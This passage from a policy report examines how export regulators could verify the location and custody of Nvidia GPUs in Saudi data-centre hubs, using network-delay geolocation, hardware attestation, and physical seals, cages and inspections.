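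The other choice is v, the signal speed. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km a second, according to IETF (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. That is 200 km per millisecond, and because the signal travels there and back, each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to 100 km of distance. Light in a vacuum travels at about 300,000 km a second, which gives 150 km of distance per millisecond of round-trip time.

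Most internet traffic travels through fibre, so the fibre figure is usually realistic. But a strict bound has to use the vacuum figure, because radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at close to vacuum speed. A chip replying over such a link could be outside the fibre circle, though never outside the vacuum circle.

The stricter figure, vacuum speed, makes it harder for a chip to pass even when it is where its owner says it is. IAPS tested this on real network timings and thought that nearby chips might often fail to answer fast enough, perhaps in more than half of cases. In one of its examples, a chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka, about 400 km away, with an average round trip of 9.33 milliseconds. At fibre speed, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which excludes China. At vacuum speed, the radius is about 1,400 km, which reaches Shanghai, so the reply would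 not show that the chip was outside China. A landmark in Tokyo would probably solve the problem.

### The same reading in Riyadh and Dammam

Suppose a landmark in Riyadh measures a round trip of 2.0 milliseconds to a GPU in Hub A's ninth rack, and the chip needs at least 0.5 milliseconds of that for processing. That leaves at most 1.5 milliseconds for travel, so the GPU is within 150 km of the landmark at fibre speed, or 225 km at vacuum speed. The nearest foreign territory, in Bahrain and Qatar, is about 400 km from Riyadh. Both circles lie inside Saudi Arabia, so the verifier can use the 225 km limit and still show that the GPU is in the country.

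The same reading taken from a landmark in Dammam, on the Gulf coast, would be much less useful. Bahrain begins about 40 km away, so even the 150 km circle covers the whole country and the northern tip of Qatar. The 225 km circle covers most of Qatar and reaches roughly as far as the Iranian coast. The reading would be consistent with either a chip in an authorised data centre in Dammam or one reexported to Bahrain.

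The maximum reply time therefore depends on the question. The times below are for a landmark very close to where the chip should be. They are based on the speed of light in a vacuum and exclude processing time.

| Possibility to rule out | How far away it is | Longest travel time that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| A chip declared in Riyadh is in China | About 3,000 km | About 20 milliseconds |
| A chip declared in Riyadh is outside Saudi Arabia | About 400 km | About 2.6 milliseconds |
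| A chip declared in Dammam is in Bahrain | About 40 km | About 0.26 milliseconds |
| A chip declared in Hub A is in Hub B | 100 m at most | Less than 0.7 microseconds |

Much of the debate about chip smuggling concerns China, and for a chip in Riyadh, ruling out China is the easiest of these tests. Showing that the chip is still in Saudi Arabia requires a reply nearly eight times as fast as the one needed to rule out China.

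No ordinary network measurement can distinguish the two halls. If Hub A and Hub B were 100 metres apart, their distances from any landmark would differ by at most 100 metres. Over a direct fibre, that changes the round trip by at most one microsecond, which is far less than ordinary network variation. Producing a digital signature alone takes many microseconds, and the verifier would need to know the total processing time to within a fraction of a microsecond to see the difference.

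Much finer measurement is possible over very short distances. In the IETF draft's example, a round trip of one nanosecond between two devices puts them within a metre of each other. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also says that a landmark very close to a device should be capable of high precision. This would require special timing equipment inside the hall, wired directly to the chips. The measurement would show only that the chips were near the equipment, so someone would still have to check that nobody had moved the equipment.

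### Where landmarks would go in the Gulf

A single landmark in Riyadh could serve data centres in and around the capital, because the borders are far away. Dammam and neighbouring Khobar would need at least one of their own, and replies to it would have to be very fast. Replies to a landmark in Jeddah could be slower, since Sudan is a little over 200 km away across the Red Sea. The implementation plan likewise recommends placing landmarks most densely near the borders of restricted countries.

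Delay also depends on the route a message takes. The plan warns that in places with less developed networks, providers may send domestic traffic through another country. If Hub A and the Riyadh landmark used different providers that exchanged traffic abroad, a message between two buildings in the same city could travel thousands of kilometres. The plan recommends putting landmarks in data centres with direct connections to the chip users' internet providers.

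Landmarks close to the chips give tighter limits, but they may also be easier for an adversary to reach. IAPS notes that anyone with physical access to a landmark could make it report false times. A landmark in Hub A would be the most precise, but the hub's operator, whose compliance is in question, would have physical access to it. A better site might be a separate building in Riyadh, run by someone with no stake in the result. The extra distance would hardly matter, since even 50 km more leaves the circle well inside the kingdom.

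Adding landmarks further away does little to narrow the region. Dammam is about 390 km from Riyadh, so a GPU in Hub A might reply to a Dammam landmark after 5 milliseconds of travel. The vacuum circle around Dammam would then have a radius of 750 km and contain the entire 225 km circle around Riyadh.

Distant landmarks are more useful as a check on the others. Suppose the delay measured from the Riyadh landmark places a chip within 225 km of it, and the delay measured from the Dammam landmark places the same chip within 150 km of that one. These two areas do not overlap, so no single chip could have given both replies. One of the landmarks may be faulty or under someone else's control, or two machines may be answering with the same key.

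### Why a slow reply proves little

A reply with 1.5 milliseconds of travel time rules out every place more than 225 km away. If the travel time is 30 milliseconds, the strict circle has a radius of 4,500 km, which includes parts of western China. The chip could be there or in Hub A behind a congested link.

Delays can be very large even when no one is cheating. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Estimating distance directly from those times would wrongly place Shanghai farther from Seoul than Bratislava is.

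*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a machine's operator can always add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than physics allows. A verifier should therefore ask the operator of Hub A to show that its GPUs are near Riyadh, rather than infer from a slow reply that they are somewhere else.

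O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted location whenever a measurement fails to rule that out, and IAPS suggests a fixed time limit for replies. Either rule removes the benefit of deliberate delay because slow chips fail, but compliant chips on bad connections would fail too. The implementation plan proposes comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings continue. That seems right for a first response, because repeating the test takes almost no effort and one fast reply is enough to pass.

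Commentators disagree about whether anyone could make a chip seem closer than it is. Dorsey (2026) wrote in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that attackers can only add delay. IAPS and O'Gara et al. warn that private connections can be faster than the public internet. Dorsey's claim holds for the vacuum bound, since no connection can carry a signal faster than light in a vacuum. But if the verifier has assumed ordinary internet speeds, a chip on a faster link can appear closer than it is. A verifier in Riyadh loses nothing by using the vacuum bound, so it has little reason to take that risk.

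The main published safeguards are to use many landmarks, take repeated measurements and keep a register of where each chip should be. Some methods also tolerate dishonest landmarks if they are a small enough share. IAPS does not expect these measures to stop every determined and well-funded adversary. It compares the system to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets past it.

### Accuracy in published tests

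Published results range from tens of kilometres to thousands, depending mostly on where the landmarks were. Alpay and Alpay tested rented cloud GPUs, using public measurement points as landmarks. For a machine in Sofia, 30 landmarks gave usable times, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. It excluded New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

Two further tests used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measurement devices.

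| Machine tested | Devices used | Radius from the nearest device | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site |

In both tests, the measurements excluded all 11 false locations that Alpay and Alpay tried. One more landmark device replied in the B200 test, but they discarded it because its response time was physically impossible for its registered location. The method therefore depends on accurate records of where the landmarks are.

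Alpay and Alpay calculated these figures at fibre speed. A strict bound would be about 50% larger, which for the nearest device in the B200 test means about 118 km instead of 79 km. That would be more than enough to show that a device in Riyadh is in Saudi Arabia, but not a device in Dammam. The timed replies also came from the network connection of the machine that held the GPU, and a separate test of memory timings identified the GPU itself.

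IAPS puts the usual accuracy of delay-based methods at between 10 and 1,000 km, and cites algorithms with a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) reports that a method that tolerates some dishonest landmarks located machines to within 100 km over much of a test area focused on the United States. According to the implementation plan, that took 450 landmarks, while researchers in Europe achieved similar accuracy with 80. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in support of US tracking legislation, gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 km).

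A median error is much weaker evidence than a bound. If the median is 100 km, half of the estimates are off by more than that, and the worst could be off by much more. The implementation plan would convert delays to distances with a curve that about 95 per cent of past measurements fall within, so roughly one measurement in twenty could mislead even if nobody cheats. Such estimates are sensible for deciding which chips to look at first, but to prove that a chip is in Saudi Arabia, a verifier would do better to rely on the formula and a nearby landmark.

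O'Gara and colleagues list the accuracy achievable in different regions as an open question, particularly in and around countries under export controls. Results from Europe and the United States, where networks are dense, may not carry over to Saudi Arabia. A verifier could test this fairly cheaply by measuring delays to machines at known locations in Riyadh, Jeddah and Dammam.

### The H100 prototype and the cost of a network

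Avellar and Grunewald write that developers have already built a "rudimentary version" of the system for Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' software on Google's machines, for its landmarks. Nvidia has since built its own delay-based tool, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

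The prototype is good evidence that an existing chip can take part without new hardware, and that a verifier can rent landmarks instead of building them. However, a customer who rents a server may know only the city or region where the software is running. If the landmark could be anywhere within 30 km of its assumed position, the verifier has to add 30 km to the radius for a strict measurement.

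US trade associations have objected that the technology is untested and asked for validation "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that nobody can test a system at that scale while industry opposes deploying it. Both points have some merit. A demonstration on a few chips cannot show how often chips in their permitted locations would fail the check, and even a low failure rate matters in a large fleet. If 1 per cent of the 35,000 chips that Humain could buy in 2025 failed, someone would have to explain 350 failures. A trial in a few large data centres would provide much of the missing evidence without a worldwide launch.

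Cost estimates are low by industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The landmark range matches the assumptions Transformer reports, which are 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) also says that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

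IAPS's 2024 estimate was lower still, at less than $1 million to set up a system and run it for several years. IAPS assumed a few dozen landmarks at most, each costing $2,000 to $6,500 a year after installation. A few dozen might be enough to show that chips are not in China or Russia, which was IAPS's aim. Distinguishing Dammam from Bahrain takes more landmarks, and ten around the Gulf would cost about $250,000 a year at the higher price.

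These estimates cover software and servers but not the people who would investigate failed checks, and BIS has few people to spare. If most failures turned out to be network faults, investigating them could easily cost more than the landmarks.

### What a passed check certifies

A precise certificate for the GPU in the ninth rack would state roughly that a device using this GPU's key was within 225 km of the Riyadh landmark when it answered a new challenge at 14:00 on 3 March. The certificate refers to the key because the landmark cannot detect the chip itself. Whether the key is still inside the right GPU depends on how well the hardware protects it.

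The certificate does not identify the hall, because moving the rack into Hub B would change the reading by no more than about a microsecond. It also covers only the moment of the reply, so two passed checks a day apart leave nearly 24 hours without a measurement. This gap matters less for a trip abroad, because a rack of 72 GPUs weighs more than a tonne and needs power, cooling and network connections. Few people would move one to Bahrain and back between checks. But handing the GPUs to another user overnight requires no transport, and more frequent location checks would not reveal it.

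Avellar and Grunewald point out that delay measurement works only after someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network, so a diversion during shipping or storage would go undetected at the time. The same limitation applies whenever an operator later switches a chip off or takes it out of service. Data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security raise a similar difficulty, which O'Gara and colleagues leave as an open question.

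A GPU that has never answered the verifier may be in a customs warehouse in Riyadh, waiting for a cooling system, or on its way to another country. The verifier can notice that it is missing only by knowing that it exists and when it should have come online. The implementation plan would require owners to report events such as a resale or a decommissioning, so that chips do not drop out of the measurements without explanation. While a chip is not answering, the verifier would have to rely on the owner's word or a physical inspection.

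## What attestation proves about a device

Since a delay check times whatever holds a GPU's key, the verifier also needs evidence that the key belongs to a real Nvidia GPU and has stayed inside it. Attestation can provide much of this evidence. The chip uses a key stored inside it to sign a statement about its identity and firmware, and a verifier checks the statement against the maker's records. Nvidia describes this as proof that a GPU is "genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware". Attestation doesn't show where the GPU is or who is using it.

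### How a GPU gets its key

Attestation starts with a device identity key, which the factory burns into fuses in the silicon. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), which examined the H100, the key is unique to each GPU and nobody can change it. Only a small security processor inside the GPU appears to have access to it. Nvidia keeps much of this design secret, so the paper draws partly on patents and driver code. Details may differ in newer GPUs.

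Each secret key has a matching public key, which lets other people check signatures made with the secret key without being able to forge them. Anyone can generate a secret key, so having one does not show who made a chip. Nvidia therefore issues a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device.

The company certifies each GPU through a chain of certificates. The chain starts with a root certificate authority, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the unit that provisions devices, and the individual GPU. Nvidia (2026) describes a similar chain for the switch trays that connect the GPUs in a rack. Headquarters holds one of the intermediate keys, and each factory has its own for certifying the devices it makes.

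The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives from the secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware. A change to that firmware therefore changes the attestation key but not the device identity key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which makes a chain of five certificates.

### What the verifier checks

A measurement here is a hash, a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes. An H100's report contains 64 measurement records, covering items such as firmware and configuration settings, and identifies the versions of the driver and firmware. Verification goes roughly as follows:

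1. The verifier collects the GPU's certificates but uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one.
2. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks Nvidia whether each certificate is still good.
3. It sends the GPU a new random number and asks for a report.
4. The GPU returns a report that includes the number, signed with its attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature, then fetches Nvidia's reference values for the driver and firmware versions in the report.
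6. It compares the measurements with those values. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

A customer can run these checks on its own machine or send the evidence to Nvidia's cloud service, which returns a signed result, according to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*. Nvidia's free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, checks GPUs daily or on demand, but it supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs. If Hub A's racks held Blackwell GPUs, its operator could collect 1,152 pass-or-fail results every day without anyone entering the hall.

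### Four separate claims

The conclusion that a particular chip is where it should be combines four claims. A passed attestation supports some of them much better than others, though people often treat it as proof of all four.

| Claim | What a valid report shows | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| The key is genuine | Nvidia certified the key and has not revoked it | Trust in Nvidia |
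| The key is in this physical chip | Something with access to the key answered a new challenge | Hardware that keeps the key inside, and an inspection to match it to a board |
| The firmware is as expected | The measured parts match Nvidia's reference values | Trust in Nvidia's values |
| The chip is in a given place | Nothing | A delay measurement or an inspection |

A valid chain of certificates is strong evidence that a key is genuine, because producing the chain requires one of Nvidia's signing keys or a certified device.

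It is harder to show that the key is in this physical chip. If someone had extracted the key from a GPU and copied it to an ordinary server, the server could produce valid signatures too. A signature therefore ties the key to the chip only as reliably as the hardware resists physical attack, and O'Gara and colleagues consider robust tamper protection essential for such mechanisms. Even if the key has never left its GPU, an inspector cannot tell from the report alone which GPU in a rack of 72 produced it.

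Attestation can establish the firmware claim without a timing check or a visit, but only for the parts it measures. Measuring every register and all of a GPU's memory would be impractical, so Nvidia measures selected firmware and settings. A match shows that these are what Nvidia released, though they may still have flaws. Attestation also doesn't cover the customer's own software. It is still useful for location checks if the measured firmware includes the code that answers landmark servers, because the verifier could then rule out a modified version that signs replies on behalf of another machine.

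Alpay and Alpay point out that Nvidia's attestation does not establish where a machine is. The operator of Hub A could receive a challenge in Riyadh, forward it to a GPU in another country and send back that GPU's report with valid signatures. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report, but the operator can still fetch a new one from somewhere else.

Forwarding takes time, so a delay measurement can detect it, but timing the whole attestation would work badly. If the GPU took an unpredictable extra 10 milliseconds to prepare its report, the strict distance limit would grow by 1,500 km. It is better to attest the GPU first and then time a short signature, provided the attestation covers the signing key.

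Fleet Intelligence cannot substitute for that measurement. It can display GPUs by "compute zones", groups of machines that a customer has enrolled at the same physical or cloud location, but a label chosen at enrolment is not independent evidence of location.

### What the report leaves out

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in a verified result. Version 3.0 has 31 fields for each GPU, and most of them show whether the certificates, signatures and reference values passed their checks. The others include the hardware model, the driver and firmware versions, a unique device identifier, and whether secure boot and debugging are on.

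None of them records:

- the owner of the GPU
- its operator
- the tenant renting it
- the workload it is running
- the number of any export licence
- the law that governs the building

Two fields could mislead someone looking for the GPU's owner. One names the issuer of the attestation result. The other, "oemid", identifies the firmware manufacturer, which would be the same whoever bought the GPU.

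The omissions make sense because Nvidia developed the system for customers who want to process sensitive data on someone else's machine and need to know that the hardware is genuine before they send anything. Those customers already know who they are and what they plan to run, but BIS does not, and a GPU cannot measure most of what BIS would want to know.

Suppose Hub A and Hub B have GPUs of the same model with the same firmware. The GPUs' reports would have the same form and firmware results, but different identifiers and signatures. A verifier could tell the two devices apart, but would need a separate record to know which hall each was in. If technicians moved the ninth rack into Hub B, where the US authorisation does not apply, its GPUs would return the same identifiers and pass the same checks as before.

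### Tying a key to a board and a rack

Inventory lists use serial numbers, but attestation identifies a key that nobody can see. The manual for nvidia-smi, Nvidia's GPU management tool, describes a serial number that matches the one printed on the board. The GPU's unique identifier (UUID) isn't printed on any label. Nvidia's list of signed fields doesn't include the board's serial number, so someone has to connect that number to the key by other means.

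The easiest method is to run nvidia-smi on the server and record the serial number and UUID together. But the operator controls the server and could alter its software to display whichever serial numbers are listed in the authorisation.

A factory record would be more reliable. Before a board shipped, Nvidia could record its printed serial number with the identity certificate of each GPU on it (a board can carry more than one). An inspector in Hub A could later choose a board, read its label, connect directly to its server and request a new report. The inspector would first have to disconnect the server from the network so that it could not forward the request to another GPU.

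Checking labels alone can miss smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald discuss a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. It alleges that non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for equipment already smuggled to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number and then attesting a powered-on chip, because a dummy that passes the serial-number check could not pass attestation.

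An inspector could test a random sample of GPUs instead of every one. If 58 of the 1,152 GPUs in Hub A, or about 5 per cent, did not match their records, a sample of 60 would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

The rack is harder to tie to a key. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) lists fields for the serial number of the chassis that holds a GPU, and for its slot, tray and position within the server. All of these would stay the same if the whole rack moved into Hub B, because they only describe where the GPU is in the rack. The driver also reports these values, and they are not among the signed fields.

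Nvidia has one optional signed field that could help. It contains identifiers for a GPU's connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs together. Switch trays can also have their own certificates, and Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists some for the Vera Rubin generation. A verifier might therefore be able to show that 72 GPUs share the same switches, which would be good evidence that they are in the same rack. Somebody would still have to record which hall the rack is in.

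Any such record becomes outdated as parts fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent of 1,056 GPUs a year. At that rate, Hub A would replace about five of its 1,152 GPUs a year. The figure comes from fewer than five replacements a year among A100s and H100s, so it is only a rough guide to newer hardware.

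A replacement GPU has a different key and serial number. The old key leaves with the old GPU and remains valid unless Nvidia revokes it. If nobody updated the record, the verifier would find an unknown GPU in Hub A and be unable to find the old one.

A dishonest operator could also report a working GPU as broken and sell it. Selling five a year would divert chips slowly, but the 35,000 chips that Humain could buy in 2025 would need nearly 160 replacements a year, enough to fill two racks. Before accepting a replacement, a verifier should probably ask for evidence of what happened to the old GPU, such as a receipt from Nvidia's repair service.

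Other maintenance causes less trouble. A firmware update can change the attestation key, so the record should use the identity key, which does not change. Moving a GPU to a new chassis changes its reported position, but its key stays linked to the board's serial number.

### Relying on the manufacturer

Nvidia certifies the keys, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates remain valid. The sample certificate in Nvidia's *API Documentation* lists the issuer as Nvidia Corporation in the US. A verifier checking a GPU in a Saudi building under G's law therefore depends on a company that US courts and agencies can give orders to.

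Checking the results locally reduces this dependence only slightly. Intel's attestation service can use a local verifier for Nvidia GPUs, but the verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* shows that anyone can query the service that publishes the reference values, so G could keep its own archive of them, although Nvidia would still have chosen the values.

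Anyone who controlled Nvidia's signing keys could certify a key that was not in a GPU, approve altered firmware or revoke a legitimate GPU's certificate. BIS has some protection because it can penalise Nvidia for breaking export rules, but it would still be relying on a company that profits from selling the GPUs. Saudi Arabia and G would also have to rely on Nvidia, and they have much less power over it.

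China raised a stronger version of this concern in July 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

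The company took a similar position when its plans for fleet-monitoring software became public that December. It said customers would install the software themselves, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* quotes it as saying "There is no kill switch". Nvidia has since released the code that runs on customers' machines and describes that code as read-only. Outsiders can inspect that code, but not the GPU's proprietary firmware.

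Nvidia's answer deals with remote shutdown more directly than with tracking, and it does not rule out a less drastic form of control, which is revoking certificates. Revoking a GPU's certificate does not in itself stop the GPU from computing, but a verifier following the usual checks would reject its reports. If an export authorisation required valid attestation, Nvidia could put Hub A's operator in breach by revoking certificates, even though every GPU still worked. Saudi Arabia and G might accept that there is no kill switch and still want a say in when revocation has legal consequences.

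A state or operator could reduce the dependence by certifying the GPUs itself. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, would let a data-centre operator or tenant issue its own certificate for a device. The operator or tenant would have to trust the manufacturer when issuing the certificate, but could check later reports against its own root. A device could hold certificates from several parties, so G and Saudi Arabia could each issue one for the same GPU in Hub A while BIS continued to use Nvidia's.

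The draft also describes a defence against someone copying a device's factory secret before delivery. In Caliptra, an open design for a chip's security core, one identity key depends partly on random data that the owner can write into fuses when the device arrives, so a copy of the factory secret would not be enough to reproduce that key.

Hub A could use these methods only if its hardware supported them. According to its documentation, Nvidia doesn't allow certificates from anyone else for the external security chips in its systems. These chips are separate from the GPU's own key. Alpay and Alpay identify a GPU from small differences in its memory timing instead of using the manufacturer's key. This removes the need to trust Nvidia's certificates, but someone would still have to record each GPU's timing pattern and be certain which GPU they were measuring.

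## What the host can do with physical access

Nvidia controls the certificates for Hub A's GPUs, but the GPUs are in a Saudi building that other people lock, power and guard. Custody means physically possessing hardware or being able to take it, and legal control means having the right to decide what happens to it. State G could have legal control over the services in Hub A without employing anyone in Riyadh. A security guard with a master key has no legal rights over the racks but could let somebody in to remove one.

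A hub under US law would give US courts more authority over the operator, but it would still stand on Saudi ground and use Saudi electricity. Reporting on the hub law sometimes treats legal control as if it brought custody. In May 2025, according to EnterpriseAM, Bloomberg suggested that the law could give the United States control over computing power in Saudi "data embassies" and so keep it from China. By 2026 some of the discussion in the kingdom had moved on to who controls infrastructure, operations and keys "when conditions change", which Asharq Al-Awsat's *IBM* (2026) describes as the dominant question at an industry roundtable on Saudi digital sovereignty.

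### Doors, power and network links

Lawyers commenting on the draft describe who would operate each kind of hub but give few details about physical access. The table combines what they report with some inferences.

| | Private Hub | Extended Hub | Virtual Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Guest state, except in emergencies | Operator, probably with the same exception | Saudi service provider |
| Power | Saudi Arabia provides "necessary resources" | The same, unless the parties agree otherwise | No special promise reported |
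| Network links | Saudi Arabia pledges to safeguard them | The same, unless the parties agree otherwise | No special promise reported |
| Maintenance | Presumably the guest state | Presumably the operator | Presumably the service provider |
| Guards | Saudi Arabia provides "protection" | The same, unless the parties agree otherwise | Presumably the service provider |

Al Tamimi & Company is the source for the promises of protection and resources. The source for the pledge on connectivity is O'Connell, who expects it to appear in the bilateral agreements. "Protection" could mean police patrols in the street or armed guards at the entrance. Guards at the entrance would in practice decide whether anyone, including G's own engineers, could reach the hall.

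Repair technicians have more hands-on access to GPUs than almost anyone else, but none of these commentaries mentions maintenance contracts. A guest state could formally manage a Private Hub but hire a Saudi contractor to replace its failed parts. Saudi Arabia also decides which foreign engineers get visas and which spare parts clear customs.

The host can stop a hub without entering it, by cutting its power or network connection. If Hub A's 16 racks draw 135 kilowatts each, they need about 2.2 megawatts before cooling, and backup generators usually have fuel for a few days at most. A lawyer quoted by Computer Weekly said Saudi Arabia still had to address private fibre lines that would carry foreign data "without monitoring". Such a line would make Hub A less dependent on local internet providers, but it would cross Saudi land, where Saudi authorities could cut it.

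### When Saudi officials could enter

O'Connell reports that Saudi authorities could enter a Private Hub only to deal with critical threats such as a fire or a national emergency. The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017) has a narrower exception, which covers only emergencies that require immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. A "national emergency" need not endanger the building. A war or a large cyberattack might qualify, and Saudi Arabia would presumably be the one to declare it. G could ask for a tighter definition in its bilateral agreement.

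Estonia depends on its host for access too. Luxembourg provides the premises in working order, leases them to Estonia and commits to letting Estonia's representative in. Either government can take a dispute about these terms to a tribunal of three arbitrators, but the parties have two months to make the first appointments. Arbitration may eventually lead to compensation or an order to restore access, but it would be too slow to preserve evidence of what happened inside while Estonia was shut out.

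The rules for Extended Hubs are less clear. On Al Tamimi's reading, the limits on entry would also apply to them unless the parties agree otherwise. But EnterpriseAM's *Sovereign AI data centers to land in the Kingdom under new draft law* describes the operator as managing the hub "in compliance with Saudi law", while the guest state oversees its own legal framework for the data. If that is right, Saudi fire, labour or building inspectors might have ordinary reasons to visit Hub A.

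CMS's table of privileges lists "N/A" for Virtual Hubs. Police could therefore probably search Hub B under the same Saudi rules that apply to any company's premises. H's law would cover the customers' files, but if police seized a server in an unrelated investigation of the service provider, they would also take the files on it.

Saudi Arabia's promise to help enforce foreign court orders also concerns content and, according to EnterpriseAM, applies "within the bounds of Saudi law". The commentaries describe no such help with hardware. If a court in H ordered Hub B's service provider to surrender a GPU or admit an inspector, the provider could reply that the order went beyond customer content.

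### What happens to the GPUs at termination

Saudi Arabia can terminate a hub on grounds that include national security and sovereignty, so this power has few stated limits. The commentaries do not mention a separate power to suspend a hub. According to Al Tamimi, however, the authority in charge of the law has a role in managing "terminations or modifications", which might allow it to impose a suspension.

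Reports differ on the 120-day period after termination. Pinsent Masons treats it as a minimum, while Reed Smith gives it as "up to 120 days" for some hubs. EnterpriseAM describes it as time for guest countries to retrieve their data, but Al Tamimi says it covers only Virtual Hubs. All of them describe the period as time to move data or services, or to keep legal privileges in force, and none mentions a right to remove hardware.

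Estonia negotiated such a right in Article 10 of its treaty with Luxembourg. After termination, Luxembourg may hand over Estonia's equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can identify that representative, Luxembourg must protect the equipment as it protects its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia appears. The treaty may cover this case because Estonia wanted its data to survive an occupation. A simpler version would suit G, with a named recipient, a deadline for removal and a Saudi promise not to use the GPUs in the meantime.

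US law complicates the exit. An operator can copy its data abroad in days, but it needs a US authorisation to ship advanced GPUs to most places they might go, and may need one to sell them to another company in Riyadh. Hub A's operator could have to clear the hall by a fixed date before BIS had decided where the GPUs could go. The GPUs might then sit switched off in a Saudi warehouse, where no location check could reach them. The authorisation should cover this situation before the first rack arrives.

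### Why custody affects the evidence

Chipmakers design attestation mainly to resist hostile software, such as an altered driver or code run by a malicious tenant on the same machine. Their security models generally exclude attacks by people who can open the server, or cover them only in part. Academic research in 2025 confirmed that physical access can defeat attestation on current hardware.

That limit may be acceptable to a customer who rents GPUs from a large cloud company and trusts its staff. It matters more to BIS, because the staff are among the people it wants to check. A valid report from Hub A is strong evidence that nobody has forged the GPU's identity remotely, but weaker evidence that it hasn't been forged on site by the operator, its repair contractor or a host state that has taken over the hall.

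Custody can also change without an attack on the hardware. Suppose Saudi Arabia fell out with G, removed the operator's staff and put another company in charge of Hub A. The GPUs would stay in their racks, answer the Riyadh landmark as quickly as before and return valid reports. But the operator named in the US authorisation would no longer be using them, and a verifier who saw only the technical results would have no reason to suspect the change.

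If somebody cut the hub's connection, all 1,152 GPUs would stop responding at once, even if they were still in the hall, just as they would if they were on a ship. Losing contact with every GPU at the same moment suggests a broken cable or a power failure more than theft, since thieves would need time to dismantle 16 racks. If the outage lasted a week, someone would have to inspect the hall in person.

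### Seals, cages and cameras

A tamper-evident seal is a tag or coating that is hard to remove and replace without leaving a mark. On a rack door, it would show an inspector that someone had opened the rack since the last visit, but not what they had done. However, technicians open racks often. Hub A would have faulty fans, cables and power supplies to replace as well as perhaps five failed GPUs a year, and an emergency crew might break more seals. It would probably be better to seal the trays or boards that hold the GPUs, which need opening less often, and to require the operator to photograph and report every broken seal.

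Many data centres also have cages, which are lockable mesh enclosures around one customer's racks. A cage would keep the building's staff and neighbouring tenants away from Hub A's GPUs, and make it harder for anyone to wheel a rack into Hub B unnoticed. It would do little to stop the operator, who has the key, or police with the power to demand it. An independent auditor could hold the key to a second lock, but replacing a failed power supply might then have to wait until the auditor arrived.

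Cameras can watch the cage between visits. Avellar and Grunewald point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and to the UN inspectors who installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. For data centres, they propose placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other's recording. They also suggest laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around guarded items. An operator would then have to deceive several systems at once to fake the scene.

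Software can now generate a convincing live video of a data hall, so camera feeds could be faked. Avellar and Grunewald propose that each camera prove its identity with a key stored inside it. This helps against a substituted feed, but the cameras would have the same problem as the GPUs because they would also be in a hall that the operator controls. IAEA-grade cameras are not commercially available. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial model that seems suitable, but could not confirm that it records its location and the time in its footage.

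For halls without fixed cameras, they suggest a live video tour in which an auditor tells the operator's staff where to go, which rack to open and what code to hold up. Such a tour is inexpensive and hard to rehearse. But the auditor sees only what the staff point the camera at, and two halls of identical racks look much the same on a screen. In the Riyadh example, the tour should include the door between Hub A and Hub B and an unbroken walk from the building's entrance, so that the auditor can tell which hall is on camera.

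### Visits and the Super Micro case

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive, and costly enough that BIS should save them for high-risk exports. Before a visit, the company would send the inspectors its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the people who would meet them. The inspectors would then check a random sample against those records and take photographs stamped with the time and place. Even without a list of serial numbers, an inspector could see that a hall with room for three racks is too small for the 1,152 GPUs an operator claims to have.

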